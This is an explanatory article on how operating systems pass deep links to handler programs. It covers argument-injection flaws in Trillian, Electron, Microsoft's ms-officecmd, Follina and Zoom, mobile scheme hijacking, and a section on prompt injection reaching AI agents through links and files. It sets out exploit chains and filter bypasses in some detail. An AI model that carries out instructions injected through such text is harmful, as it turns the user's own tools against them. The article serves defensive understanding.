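# Operating System URL Handlers and Deep Links as Entry Points into AI Agents

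## How clicking a link starts an application

A deep link opens a particular place or starts a particular action inside an installed application, and often carries data. When a user follows one, the operating system starts the application, or brings it to the front if it is already running, and passes it the text of the link. An ordinary web link instead makes the browser fetch a page from a server. Deep links include meeting invitations that open a video-call program and email addresses on web pages that open a new message.

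Whoever writes a link chooses the text it passes to the application, so a stranger can use a link on a web page, in an email or in a chat to send their own text to a program on someone else's computer. Desktop and mobile programs have mishandled such text for two decades. AI agents, in which a language model decides what to do based on the text it receives, now accept text from links too.

Thaler (2013) wrote in *Guidelines and Registration Procedures for New URI Schemes*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standards body, that links on Windows, iOS and Android had become a way for one program to invoke another, with the arguments inside the link. The receiving program gets the link itself, not a document the link points to, and works out what to do. Thaler put the number of applications on the mainstream platforms in the hundreds of thousands, and in the extreme case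 each might define its own kind of link.

### The parts of a link

Technical standards call a link a URI, for Uniform Resource Identifier. The more familiar URL is, strictly, a URI that also gives a means of locating the thing it names. Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, set out the grammar that all links share. A made-up link for a photo application shows most of it:

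`example://photos/album?name=Lakes%20%26%20hills&picture=3`

The word before the first colon is the URL scheme, which identifies the kind of link; `https` and `mailto` are schemes too. *Guidelines and Registration Procedures for URI Schemes* (Thaler, Hansen and Hardie, 2015) reserves the scheme `example` for documentation, so this link should open nothing on a real machine. The authority, here `photos`, follows the two slashes. In a web link the authority is the website's name, but in an application's own links it is often a word the developer picked. The path, `/album`, points to a screen or an action. The question mark opens the query, which here holds two parameters, `name` and `picture`, separated by an ampersand.

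The percent signs come from URL encoding, also called percent-encoding. A link may contain only a limited set of characters, and some of those, such as the question mark and the ampersand, serve as separators. Any other character, or a separator meant as plain data, must be written as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. `%20` stands for a space and `%26` for an ampersand, so the album's name is "Lakes & hills". A link can carry whole paragraphs encoded this way, although few people could read them comfortably.

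Berners-Lee and colleagues require the receiver to split the link into its parts before decoding them. A photo application that decoded first would treat an ampersand in the album's name as a separator and search for an album called "Lakes". They also forbid decoding the same text twice, because a percent sign left by the first pass could look like the start of another code.

The receiving program does not always control that order. In *Registering an Application to a URI Scheme*, an undated guide from the days of Internet Explorer, Microsoft warned developers that Internet Explorer decoded a link before passing it on. The Run command in Windows passed the link on unchanged, so one link could reach the same program as two different texts.

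### From the click to the program

If a photo application had claimed the scheme in the example, a click on the link would set off these steps:

1. The web page, email or chat message hands over the link. The user may never have seen where it leads: CrowdStrike's *Scheming with URLs*, a security company's study of Linux desktops, shows a message in the mail program Evolution with the target hidden behind a label. Mail programs commonly reveal the target when the pointer rests on the link, or on a phone after a long press, as Veit, Mossano and colleagues (2026) note in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails*.
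2. The browser may ask the user's permission to open another application, as Microsoft's Edge does in Microsoft's *Getting started with Protocol Handlers for your web app*.
3. The operating system reads the scheme and looks up the URL handler, the program registered with it to open links of that scheme.
4. The system starts the handler, or wakes it if it is already running, and delivers the link. Windows puts the link on the command line, the line of text that launches a program. On iOS the system calls a function inside the app, and on Android it sends the app a message called an intent.
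5. The handler splits the link, decodes the pieces and acts on them.

Another installed application can start the same sequence without any web page, by asking the operating system to open a link.

The handler's developer decides what happens in the last step, and developers have made very different choices. A mailto link can carry header fields and a message body as well as an address (Duerst, *The 'mailto' URI Scheme*, 2010). Under the IETF's *The mailto URL scheme* (1998), opening such a link only produces a draft, which the user can edit, send or discard. Under the same standard, a mail program should never send anything without showing the user all of it. Someone cited that rule in a bug report to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, because Mozilla's software let a link fill in the blind-copy field, but Mozilla closed the report as invalid.

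Remmina is a Linux program for controlling other computers remotely. CrowdStrike found that a single click on a `vnc` link starts Remmina and immediately connects it to whatever computer the link names, using the user name and password in the link.

### Where the registration lives

On Windows, a program becomes the handler for a scheme through entries in the registry, the system's central database of settings. According to Microsoft's guide, the developer adds a key named after the scheme, marks it as a link type, and stores the command that starts the program under that key, with a placeholder for the link.

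On Linux desktops, each program comes with a description file that lists the schemes it handles, and the desktop gathers these into an index. CrowdStrike's printout of that index from an Ubuntu 21.04 system, before the user installs anything, contains 27 schemes, including ones for web and mail links, software packages, help pages, video streams and remote desktops. Users, administrators and software makers can change which program opens each kind of link by writing to a file called `mimeapps.list`, whose format Faure and Lortie (2014) specified.

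An iOS app declares the URL schemes it handles in a file inside the app named `Info.plist`, as the Cocoacasts tutorial *How to add a URL scheme to your app* shows. macOS apps do the same. An Android app lists the links it handles in its manifest, the file that describes the app to the system. Google tells developers in *Create deep links* to mark such an entry as "browsable", because otherwise a click in a browser cannot open the app.

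An application can register a URL scheme without the user noticing. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, registers one on macOS, Linux and Windows after the user sends a first message, with no separate installation command.

### A name without an owner, a link without a sender

Unlike a domain name, a custom scheme (one that an application's developer makes up) has no owner. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps a public list of schemes, and Thaler and colleagues opened its provisional entries to anyone, first come, first served. Developers can also skip the list altogether. In 2013 Thaler thought that publicly known schemes were probably a small minority of those in use, because registration takes effort and time and mostly just lowers the risk of a name clash. In a 2012 experiment, he submitted more than 75 unregistered schemes that Wikipedia listed as in use.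 All of them were added to the list after two weeks, and the expert review contributed little beyond a warning about one of them.

Two applications on one device can claim the same scheme. On iOS, the system's choice between them is "undefined," according to Apple's *Defining a custom URL scheme for your app*. Android shows a menu unless the user has already picked a default. Verified links avoid this conflict because they are ordinary https links that the operating system gives to an app only after the website's owner has confirmed the app's association with the site.

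The handler also learns little about where a link came from. iOS has a field for the sending app, but Apple's *sourceApplication* limits it to senders from the same development team. The field is empty for a link from the Safari browser or the Notes app, according to *Custom URL Scheme Handler with Source Validation*, part of the mobile app testing guide from the non-profit group OWASP. Android has a "referrer" field, but it can also be empty, and any app can forge it. Microsoft's *Activity.Referrer Property*, which reproduces Android's documentation, describes it as "not a security feature". The Windows command line in Microsoft's guide contains the link and nothing about its origin. Even a reliable field would identify only the sending app, such as a browser, and not the page that held the link or the person who wrote it. The photo application cannot tell whether a link came from the user's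 own notes or a stranger's email.

Platform makers have mostly left this problem to the developers of the receiving program. Apple warns that URL schemes are a possible route of attack, and tells developers to check every parameter and to prevent links from triggering actions that endanger the user's data, such as deleting content. Microsoft's guide tells them to confirm any dangerous action with the user first. Thaler and colleagues recommend that a scheme's default action be "safe", meaning that opening a link should not commit anyone to anything further.

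### AI agents, prompt injection and MCP servers

A developer can follow that advice fairly easily when a link can trigger only a few actions in a program, such as showing an album or joining a call. It is harder to follow for an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools such as files, a terminal, a browser or connected accounts.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent why a test keeps failing. The agent's software sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to read the test's log file, so the software opens the file and sends back the contents. The log shows that a component is missing. The model then outputs a command to install it, and the software runs the command in the terminal, usually with the programmer's permissions. The software sends each result back to the model, and the model, rather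 than the programmer, chooses the next file or command until it reports that the test passes.

In that exchange, the model received both the programmer's request and the contents of the log file as text, and models do not reliably distinguish the two. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a language model treats text from an outsider as instructions from its user. If a stranger had been able to write an instruction into the log file, the model might have carried it out with the same tools it used for the repair.

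Many agents can be given extra tools. An MCP server is a program or remote service that provides them through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to other software. For example, one server might let the agent read a calendar, and another might let it search a company's database. Each addition makes the agent more useful to its owner but also increases what an injected instruction could make it do. An MCP server that runs locally is also another program on the user's computer, with whatever access the user's account allows.

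Operating systems pass links to AI agents the same way they pass them to photo viewers and mail programs. For example, a link to Claude Code opens the agent in a new terminal window with the link's text already in the input box. The user must press Enter to submit it.

How much harm a link can do depends partly on which program receives it, which is uncertain because nobody owns the scheme. It also depends on whether that program reads the text as the name of an album, part of a command, or a request to a language model, and on what authority the program then uses. The photo application needs access to some pictures, while a coding agent may have access to the user's files, a terminal and several logged-in accounts.

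## Desktop link handlers: how a link became a command

Windows passes a link to its handler on the command line, where programs also read their options. An option changes how a program runs, and can make it fill the screen, save a log or start a second program. If the handler treats part of a link as an option, whoever wrote the link gains some control over the program. This flaw, called argument injection, appeared in a chat program in 2007, in a family of messaging apps in 2018 and in Windows itself in 2021.

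Desktop links have failed for other reasons too. Some handlers built file names or scripts from a link's text, and many programs opened any link a user clicked without checking its scheme. Zoom bypassed a browser safeguard to save its users a click.

### How a file name becomes an option

A hypothetical picture viewer, `picview`, shows a picture when a user types `picview lake.jpg`. If the user adds the `--erase` option, as in `picview lake.jpg --erase`, the program deletes the picture after showing it.

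The developer now registers `picview` for a URL scheme. The handler takes a file name from the link, decodes it and adds it to the command. An ordinary link produces the first command. But a stranger can write a link whose file name is `lake.jpg --erase`, with the space percent-encoded. Decoding restores the space, so the handler builds the second command. The program splits the line at the space and treats the two parts as a file name and an option. Nothing in the command shows that both came from the same field of a link.

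Quotation marks fix this version of the problem:

`picview "lake.jpg --erase"`

The text between the marks now counts as one argument. The program looks for a file with that odd name, finds none and stops.

Quoting fails if the file name contains a quotation mark, which ends the quotation early, so the rest of the name can again be read as an option. The developer has to reject quotation marks in the name or convert them into a form that the program reads as plain characters. Quoting also does nothing if the entire file name is `--erase`, because the program removes the quotation marks before it examines the argument, and what remains is identical to the option.

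An end-of-options marker, by convention two dashes standing alone, handles that case:

`picview -- "--erase"`

A program that follows the convention treats everything after the marker as a file name. If a stray quotation mark splits the name in two, both halves still come after the marker, so `picview` would look for two files and erase neither.

Claude Code later had an argument injection flaw in its handling of links, but the earlier cases come from chat and office software.

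### Trillian and the 2008 survey

McFeters, Rios and Carter surveyed flaws in link handlers in *URI Use and Abuse* (2008). They published small tools that list the schemes registered on a Windows, Linux or Mac computer. The Windows tool also prints the command behind each scheme, which they considered its most important use because the command shows where the link's text will go.

One such command opened `aim` links in Trillian, a chat program for several messaging networks. Its two arguments were the link, in quotation marks, and the name of a file where Trillian saved start-up data. A quotation mark inside the link ended the first argument early, so the rest of the link could supply a different file name. Trillian then wrote its data, including the full link, to that file. In the researchers' demonstration, the file was in the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically, so the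 attacker's commands ran after the next restart.

The same scheme had a second flaw that did not involve options. Trillian copied the link's text into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length, so a long link could overwrite adjacent memory. Links still expose memory errors like this one. In its 2021 study of Linux desktops, CrowdStrike found four in the library Remmina uses to connect to remote computers. A malicious server could trigger them once the victim clicked a link. Ubuntu loads programs at random memory addresses, which made the errors hard to exploit, and the library's maintainer worked with CrowdStrike on patches.

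An attacker could exploit the Trillian flaws, which became public in July 2007, when a victim visited a familiar website and clicked nothing suspicious. McFeters and colleagues stressed that if the site was vulnerable to cross-site scripting, which lets an outsider run code in a site's pages, the attacker could use that code to open the malicious links.

McFeters and colleagues also found problems in the browser's own schemes. Internet Explorer 7 stopped web pages from loading files on the visitor's disk through `file` links, but even at the highest security setting it let them load pictures stored inside installed programs through `res` links. A page could use this to work out which software the visitor had. An oversized number in a `res` link crashed the browser until Microsoft patched it. They also covered Firefox and Google's photo program Picasa. They demonstrated these attacks themselves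 and did not claim to have seen them in use.

Because developers' own schemes were mostly undocumented, they added, such schemes might escape the scrutiny that better-known ones received.

### One flaw in many messaging apps

Electron is a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. Each Electron program includes Chromium, the browser engine behind Google Chrome, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The program therefore accepts their command-line options too.

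In January 2018 the Electron project announced a remote code execution flaw (CVE-2018-1000006) that let an outsider run commands of their choice on a user's machine. According to Electron's *Protocol Handler Vulnerability Fix*, it affected Electron apps on Windows that register as the default handler for a scheme, however they register. macOS and Linux were not affected.

The cause was argument injection. A web page could open a link whose text ended its own argument on the command line and added new options. One Chromium option specifies a program to start for graphics work, and an attacker could set it to any command.

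Microsoft Teams was among the affected programs. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Teams URL Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2018), an advisory from a program that buys and reports software flaws, describes an attack that required the user to visit a malicious page or open a malicious file. The attacker's code ran with the current user's rights. The researcher rgod reported the Teams flaw on January 12, ten days before Electron's first fix. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in Electron on Windows* (2018), from the security team of the EU institutions, lists Skype, Slack, Signal, Twitch and GitHub Desktop as potentially affected if they registered a scheme. iTnews' *Popular web app framework allows remote code execution* adds the Visual Studio Code editor.

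Electron needed several attempts at a fix. The first, on January 22, checked any options that followed a link against a list of forbidden ones. An attacker could get past this check by writing a forbidden option in capital letters. Electron corrected this nine days later.

In May the security company Doyensec examined the corrected version for a client and found an option missing from the list. That option, described in Doyensec's *Electron Windows Protocol Handler MITM/RCE (bypass for CVE-2018-1000006 fix)* (2018), sends a program's web traffic to a different server. When a victim visited a prepared web page, Skype started and sent all its Chromium traffic to Doyensec's server. An attacker could collect login tokens this way and, in some programs, run commands. The option did not redirect traffic that went through Node.js, including Electron's software updates.

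The Electron team already knew of the gap from Nicolas Ruff of Google, who had reported it a few days earlier. The team released a longer list on May 16. Doyensec objected to relying on a list, because Chromium's options change and Electron's developers had to remember to revise the list with every Chromium update. The search through the list also depended on alphabetical order, and one misplaced entry could go unnoticed.

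Electron suggested the end-of-options marker to developers who could not upgrade, and Doyensec recommended it to all Electron developers until the project had a more robust solution. The marker makes the list unnecessary for this purpose. Neither Electron nor Doyensec reported attacks on users.

### Microsoft's own handler

Three years later the same weakness in Teams became reachable through a handler that comes with Windows. The Office app on Windows 10 uses the scheme `ms-officecmd` to start other Microsoft programs, such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Each link specifies an application and a file or web address for it to open. A small program called LocalBridge receives the link and puts the file or web address on that application's command line.

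*Windows 10 RCE* (2021), by the German security company Positive Security, shows that a quotation mark and a space were enough to break out of the file name and add options. The researchers first tried to make Word and Excel load malicious add-ins this way, and failed. Teams was more useful because it ran on Electron. Electron's filter dropped extra options after a link, except when the link had a one-letter scheme, since the `C:` at the start of a Windows file path looks like one. The researchers used this exception to reach the graphics option from 2018 and run their own command.

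The attack worked only if the victim had Teams installed but not running. Visiting a malicious page was enough in Internet Explorer 11 and the older version of Microsoft Edge. Other browsers first asked whether to open LocalBridge, in a dialog that the researchers considered inconspicuous. A link in the mail program Thunderbird also worked.

LocalBridge also allowed a simpler deception that needed no added options. A link could make Outlook display any web page inside its own window, with no address bar. A copy of the Office login page looked convincing there, especially to someone who had just clicked what seemed to be an email address.

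Positive Security reported all this on March 10, 2021. Microsoft closed the report the next day because it appeared "to rely on social engineering", meaning the attacker had to trick a person into helping. Positive Security appealed, and within a week Microsoft reopened the case. Microsoft later classified it as critical remote code execution.

Microsoft paid a $5,000 reward, but Positive Security believed the flaw qualified for a category worth up to $50,000. The first report had used the older Edge, which Microsoft had stopped supporting one day before the report. Microsoft asked for an attack that worked without a prompt in a supported product. The researchers sent a video of one in Internet Explorer, which Microsoft still supported at the time, but Microsoft replied that flaws reachable only through that browser fell outside the program.

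They also disagreed about the fix. When Positive Security tested again in August, its attack on Teams no longer worked, but the company could still add options to other Office programs. *Micropatching "ms-officecmd" Remote Code Execution (CVE-2021-43905)* (Kolsek, 2021) describes what Microsoft had changed. LocalBridge now put quotation marks around the file name and, if the link named a local file, tried to open it before starting the application. But LocalBridge still accepted web addresses that contained a quotation mark, so an attacker could end the quotation early, as in the `picview` example. Kolsek's company, 0patch, sold its own repair, which added the marks and rejected any name that already contained one. This should not break anything legitimate, because Windows does not allow quotation marks in file names and web addresses can encode them.

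Microsoft told Positive Security in September that a patch for the injection itself would arrive within days. When the researchers published their account on December 7, they could still inject options on fully updated Windows 10 and 11 machines.

Users could not easily learn of any of this. Microsoft at first gave the flaw no catalog number because it released the fix through the Windows Store instead of Windows Update. Kolsek pointed out that some companies block the Store. The fixed file had no version number, so administrators could not easily tell which machines had it.

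In January 2022 Microsoft assigned CVE-2021-43905, and the latest LocalBridge no longer recognized `ms-officecmd` links. In its first report, Positive Security had recommended removing the handler. Neither Positive Security nor Kolsek reported attacks on users.

### A shortcut in the wrong folder

Quoting and end-of-options markers protect the command line, but a handler can still misuse a link it received correctly. Office registers separate schemes for some of its programs, such as `ms-word`, whose links contain the web address of a document. In December 2018, the researcher Andrea Micalizzi, known as rgod, reported a flaw in how Office processed that address.

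*CVE-2019-0801* (Zuckerbraun, 2019) traced the problem to how Word records recent documents. When Word opens a document from the web, it saves a shortcut to it in a folder of recently used files. Word named the shortcut after the end of the document's address, including the query. If the query contained "..", which means "go up one folder", Word followed it, so the link's author could choose the folder where Word saved the shortcut.

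The Startup folder was an obvious choice because Windows opens everything in it at each login. The shortcut only led back to the attacker's address, but the attacker's server could return something different each time, including a web page instead of a document. The server could show the victim advertisements or false warnings at every login, or record when the victim logged in and then redirect to a blank page to avoid suspicion.

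The victim had to follow the link and accept the browser's warning about opening an external program. Microsoft patched the flaw in April 2019 and gave it the company's highest exploitability rating. Zuckerbraun expected attackers to keep searching Office for weaknesses but described no attacks that used this one. He did not explain how the patch changed the way Word handled the query.

### Programs that open any link

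Browsers block `file` links from web pages, and most ask before opening another application. Many other desktop programs pass any link the user clicks to the operating system, which chooses the handler.

Positive Security's *Allow arbitrary URLs, expect arbitrary code execution* (2021) examined programs of this kind a few months before the company published its work on `ms-officecmd`. An attacker could exploit them with a link to a program on the attacker's file server, and some systems would connect to the server and run the program. A link could also open another installed application whose handler had its own flaw.

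How much the victim had to do depended on the operating system. Windows 10 connected to remote file servers without a warning and ran Java programs from them if Java was installed. Xubuntu, a version of Ubuntu with a different desktop, could connect to a server and run a file from it after a single click. The tested version of macOS usually only showed the folder containing the file.

The researchers found vulnerable programs easily, by searching open-source code for a common function that opens links. The developers' responses, as of April 2021, varied widely:

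| Program | What the victim did | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Nextcloud (file sharing) | Clicked a link on a malicious server's login page | Allowed only web links and one internal scheme |
| Telegram (messaging) | Clicked a link in a chat | Changed the filter on its servers |
| VLC (media player) | Chose "Show Containing Folder" for an item in a malicious playlist | Added a check that the target is a folder |
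| OpenOffice | Ctrl-clicked a link in a document | Planned a fix for version 4.1.10 |
| LibreOffice | Ctrl-clicked a link, with a second click on Windows | Fixed a gap in its Windows filter, but declined to change the Linux version |
| Mumble (voice chat) | Chose "Open Webpage" for a server on the public list | Allowed only web links |
| Wireshark (network analysis) | Double-clicked an address in captured traffic | Made a double-click copy the address instead |
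| Bitcoin's desktop wallet | Added a malicious address in the settings, then opened it from a menu | Planned no fix |

The developers of Dogecoin, Bitcoin ABC and Bitcoin Cash, whose wallets share code with Bitcoin's, released fixes. Bitcoin Gold's developers first replied that the problem did not qualify as a security flaw, then accepted a patch after reading a draft of the study. Positive Security found it notable that these smaller projects took the problem more seriously than Bitcoin did. The wallet attack required more persuasion than the others because the victim had to paste in the attacker's address, though cryptocurrency scammers had already talked people into riskier steps, such as entering commands in the wallet's console.

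The study also found a flaw in WinSCP, a Windows file-transfer program that registers itself as the handler for many URL schemes. Its links could contain connection settings, and one setting held a command that WinSCP ran immediately. Telegram's filter let `sftp` links through, so on a Windows computer with WinSCP installed, one click in a chat could run a command. Telegram had added `sftp` to its permitted links after a user's comment in 2015, although nobody had described a need for it. WinSCP's developers stopped links from changing the dangerous settings.

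Each developer in such a chain can blame another. LibreOffice's developers argued that protecting users from the behavior of the Xubuntu desktop was not their job. Positive Security answered that operating systems, programming frameworks and applications all had to help protect users. It recommended that applications open only URL schemes on a short approved list, and that frameworks allow only web links unless a developer enables other schemes.

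Snap, a system for packaging Linux programs, already had a list of permitted URL schemes. At first the list included only `http`, `https`, `mailto` and Snap's own `snap` scheme, which broke many programs, including Google Chrome. Snap's developers later added more schemes, but the researchers suspected that the breakage had led users to choose less restricted packages.

Many of the attacks in this study needed Java or an extra confirmation from the user. Fabian Bräunlein of Positive Security told The Daily Swig, a security news site, that the team therefore looked for a flaw in a handler that comes with Windows, which led them to `ms-officecmd`.

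### Follina

A year later attackers used a Windows handler against real targets. The Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool (MSDT) runs the Windows troubleshooters, and its `ms-msdt` scheme lets a link start one. Microsoft (2022) disclosed on May 30, 2022 that when a program such as Word opened MSDT through a link, an attacker could run code with that program's privileges. Researchers nicknamed the flaw (CVE-2022-30190) Follina.

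Opening a malicious document could be enough to trigger the attack, even if the victim never clicked a link. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2022-039* (2022), Office programs could open link handlers without any action by the user, and text from the link could then reach PowerShell, the Windows command language, as commands. *ms msdt Vulnerability*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that the attack worked with macros disabled. (Macros are small programs inside documents and a common route for attacks.) If the attacker saved the document in Rich Text Format, previewing it in a folder could set off the attack.

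By default, Office opens documents from the internet in a restricted mode called Protected View. Microsoft stated that this prevented the attack, while NCSC Ireland said that it worked in some cases, with the preview as an exception.

Before it had a patch, Microsoft advised administrators to delete the registration for `ms-msdt`. Deleting it stopped links from starting MSDT, but users could still open the troubleshooters from the settings menu. Microsoft advised against blocking the whole tool, which would have disabled the troubleshooters too.

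Microsoft released a patch on June 14 and fixed a variant in July as an extra precaution. CERT-EU noted that the June patch stopped text from reaching PowerShell as commands, but that Office could still open link handlers without asking the user.

Attackers were exploiting the flaw before the patch, according to Microsoft's advisory, as reported in Rapid7's *CVE-2022-30190* (2022). They continued afterward, presumably against computers that had not been updated. Google's *Continued cyber activity in Eastern Europe observed by TAG* (2022) describes heavy use by spies and criminals throughout June, including by two Russian military intelligence groups, APT28 and Sandworm. Sandworm used compromised government accounts to send links to malicious Office documents, mostly to media organizations in Ukraine. A criminal group sent Ukrainians documents that appeared to come from the country's tax service.

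Microsoft later announced that it would retire MSDT and remove it from new versions of Windows in 2025. Windows 10 and older releases of Windows 11 keep it.

### Zoom's way around the browser

In the cases so far, a handler or the program that called it failed to check a link. Zoom's flaw instead came from an attempt to make links faster.

In 2018 Apple changed its Safari browser to ask users before a web page opened another application, so anyone who clicked a Zoom meeting link had to approve it in a dialog. That July, Zoom updated its Mac program to install a small web server without adequately telling users, according to a later complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The server ran on the user's computer and answered only requests from that computer. When a Zoom page in the browser sent it a request, the server could open the meeting without Safari's prompt. The FTC's *Analysis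 of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* puts the number of Macs with this server at 3.8 million.

The server could not reliably distinguish Zoom's pages from others. Any website could contact it, according to Rapid7's entry for the flaw, CVE-2019-13450. In July 2019, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh disclosed that a web page could use this to put visitors into a video meeting without any further action, often with the camera on. A page could also freeze the computer with endless requests to join meetings, although Zoom had released a fix for that in May.

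Uninstalling Zoom did not remove the server, which reinstalled the program if the user later clicked a meeting link or visited a page with a meeting embedded in it.

Zoom first defended the design. In *Response to Video-On Concern*, Farley (2019), a senior Zoom security manager, called the server "a legitimate solution to a poor user experience problem" and said other conferencing companies did the same. He pointed out that the camera came on only if the host had requested video and the user had not turned it off in the settings. Zoom had no indication that anyone had used the flaw to watch people.

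Zoom reversed its position within a day. On July 9 it released an update that removed the server and added a way to uninstall Zoom completely. The update could not help people who ignored it or had already deleted Zoom. On July 10 Apple removed the server from Macs through an automatic update. Zoom's chief executive conceded the same day that the company had "misjudged the situation" over the 90 days it had been in contact with Leitschuh (Yuan (2019), in *Security Update and Our Ongoing Efforts*). On July 14 Zoom added a preview that lets people choose whether to join with video, without video or not at all.

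These changes left the ordinary link handler in place. The Register's *Wondering how to whack Zoom's dodgy hidden web server on your Mac?* (2019) warned on July 11, before the preview arrived, that a link could still bring Windows users into a meeting with the camera on if their browser opened `zoommtg` links without asking.

The FTC treated the loss of Safari's prompt as a harm in itself, alleging that Zoom had acted unfairly by bypassing the safeguard without replacing it. Zoom settled, and the FTC announced that the agreement requires the company to check that its updates do not interfere with other companies' security features.

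### Which fixes removed the cause

Most of the lasting fixes removed functionality. Once LocalBridge stopped recognizing `ms-officecmd` links, it no longer mattered how it quoted file names. Deleting the `ms-msdt` registration stopped every program, including Office, from opening MSDT through a link. Removing Zoom's server restored Safari's confirmation prompt. Nextcloud and Mumble stopped opening links with most schemes, which also protects their users from undiscovered flaws in other handlers.

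An end-of-options marker removes the cause of argument injection without removing the feature. But Electron relied on each app's developer to add the marker, and a developer unaware of the flaw would not know to do so.

Lists of forbidden items did worse. Electron's filter failed three times, first because of capital letters, then because of a missing option, and in 2021 because of its exception for drive letters. Positive Security quickly found a gap in LibreOffice's list of dangerous file types on Windows, and LibreOffice closed the gap but kept the list. Other fixes stopped the demonstrated attack but left part of the problem. Microsoft's first fix for `ms-officecmd` protected Teams but still let links add options to Word. After VLC began to check for a folder, a malicious playlist could still make Windows contact an outside server and reveal a scrambled form of the user's password.

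Developers had reasons to prefer narrower fixes. People use file-transfer links in office documents, so Positive Security suggested that OpenOffice and LibreOffice show a clear warning instead of blocking everything except web links. Electron's developers were working on a stricter rule in 2018, but it could have broken existing programs, so Doyensec thought it made sense to hold it for a major release.

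## Mobile deep links: which app receives the link

The desktop flaws came from what a program did with a link. On a phone, a link can also go to the wrong app, because two apps can claim the same custom scheme. Security researchers call it scheme hijacking when an app receives another app's links this way.

Suppose a website uses the photo application's scheme to send the application the key to a private album. A malicious flashlight app that has claimed the same scheme may receive the key instead. It could also imitate the photo application's login screen and collect the user's password. The user has to install the flashlight app first, but the app needs no special permission to claim the scheme.

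Phones normally run each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' files. Deep links carry data across that boundary, and they quickly became common among popular apps. *Automating Release of Deep Link APIs for Android Applications* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2017) examined the top 200 apps in Wandoujia, an Android app store, and found that 35% supported deep links in their first versions and 87% in their latest. Among the top 20,000 apps, though, 73% still had none.

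### How the system chooses between two apps

When several apps claim the same URL scheme, Android lets the user pick one from a menu, while Apple's systems select one automatically. *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015) found that the first app to claim a scheme typically kept it on Macs, while the last app to claim it typically got it on iOS. A malicious iPhone app could therefore take over a scheme from a genuine app the user had already installed. Apple reserved some schemes, such as the one for text messages, for its own apps, and let users choose which app handled others, such as web links.

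Xing and colleagues thought that Android's menu protected it from this attack. Two years later, Liu, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring the Insecurity of Mobile Deep Links of Android* that the menu does not appear if the malicious app is the only installed app that claims the scheme, or if it has tricked the user into making it the default.

Apple later reversed the order on iOS. Since iOS 11, the app installed first has kept the scheme, according to MITRE's *Steal Application Access Token*, an entry in a public catalog of attack methods. This helps people who already have the genuine app, but not those who install the malicious one first. Apple does not guarantee this order.

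### Hijacking on Apple systems

Xing and colleagues built working attacks to see what a hijacker could gain. On the Mac, they targeted Wunderlist, a popular to-do list app that let users sign in with a Google account. After the user signed in, the browser opened a `wunderlist` link containing a token, a secret string that gives access to an account without a password. The researchers' app had claimed the `wunderlist` scheme first, so it received the token. It then passed the token to Wunderlist, which completed the sign-in as usual, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

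On iOS they did the same to Pinterest, which received its token from the Facebook app. iOS then identified the app that sent a link, so Pinterest could have detected that this one came from an unfamiliar app. None of the apps the researchers scanned made this check. The check would not help today because Apple now hides most senders.

Apple approved the attack apps that the researchers submitted to its app stores, and the researchers removed them immediately afterward. Apple's reviewers did not appear to check whether a new app claimed a scheme that another app already used.

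To estimate how many apps were exposed, the researchers wrote a program to look for apps that open links in other apps without checking which app will receive them. Mac apps can check this with the system before opening a link, but iPhone apps could not.

| | Mac | iOS |
|---|---|---|
| Apps collected | 1,612 free apps | 200 popular apps |
| Apps that opened links through schemes | 982 | 138 |
| Apps analyzed in detail | 200 | 138 |
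| Apps flagged as exposed | 132 | 106 |
| Flagged apps tested by hand | 20, all exploitable | 20, all exploitable |

Most of the remaining apps used schemes reserved by Apple or built their links in ways the program could not follow. The exposed iOS apps included PayPal, WhatsApp and two banking apps. These figures count the apps that could lose data to a hijacker, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

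Apple and the other companies acknowledged the importance of the findings, which also covered flaws unrelated to links. For Macs, the researchers wrote a small program that warns the user when a newly installed app claims a scheme already in use. It caught all their test attacks on schemes, but it could not determine which app was the rightful one, and the researchers noted that Apple could not either.

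### How verified links work

Verified links rely on the ownership of domain names. Apple and Google both introduced them in 2015, as Universal Links and App Links respectively. On Android, the photo application could claim links to `photos.example.com` as follows:

1. The developer lists the web address in the app's manifest and turns on a setting that asks Android to verify it.
2. The website's owner places a file called `assetlinks.json` in a fixed folder on the site. The file names the app and gives the fingerprint of its signing certificate. Developers sign their apps with a secret key, and the fingerprint identifies the certificate that belongs to that key.
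3. When the user installs the app, Android downloads the file over an encrypted connection and compares the fingerprint with that of the installed app.
4. If they match, Android opens links to that address in the app without asking the user.

A malicious app can list the same address in its own manifest, but it will fail the third step. To pass, the attacker would need either the developer's signing key or control of the website. Apple's version uses a similar file, `apple-app-site-association`. *OAuth in Native Apps* (Parecki, 2024), a talk on signing in to apps, notes that systems make the check at installation and sometimes repeat it later.

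When the check failed, iOS opened the link in the browser, like any other web link, while Android originally asked the user to choose between the app and the browser. An Android app could therefore still receive links to a website whose owner had never approved it. Since Android 12, released in 2021, such links open in the browser unless the user has approved the app for that website in the settings.

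A match proves that the website's owner approved the app, but not that the link is safe, because anyone can write a link to `photos.example.com` and put whatever they like after the domain name. The same is true when the app is an AI agent.

### Few Android apps passed the check

Liu and colleagues measured how well this worked before the change in Android 12. They collected about 165,000 popular free apps from Google Play in August 2016 and compared them with a similar set from December 2014. They also loaded the home pages of a million popular websites to see which links people were likely to encounter.

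In the 2016 collection, 8,878 apps claimed web addresses. Only 415 of them had turned on verification, and 194 of those passed when the researchers checked the websites in January 2017. Another 434 apps had the right file on their websites, but their developers had apparently forgotten to turn on verification.

The apps that tried and failed did so for ordinary reasons, and some had more than one problem:

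| Problem | Apps |
|---|---|
| The website had no association file | 177 |
| The file did not list the app or the link | 60 |
| The app's manifest gave an address Android could not check | 26 |
| The website served the file without encryption | 11 |
| The file contained a formatting error | 10 |

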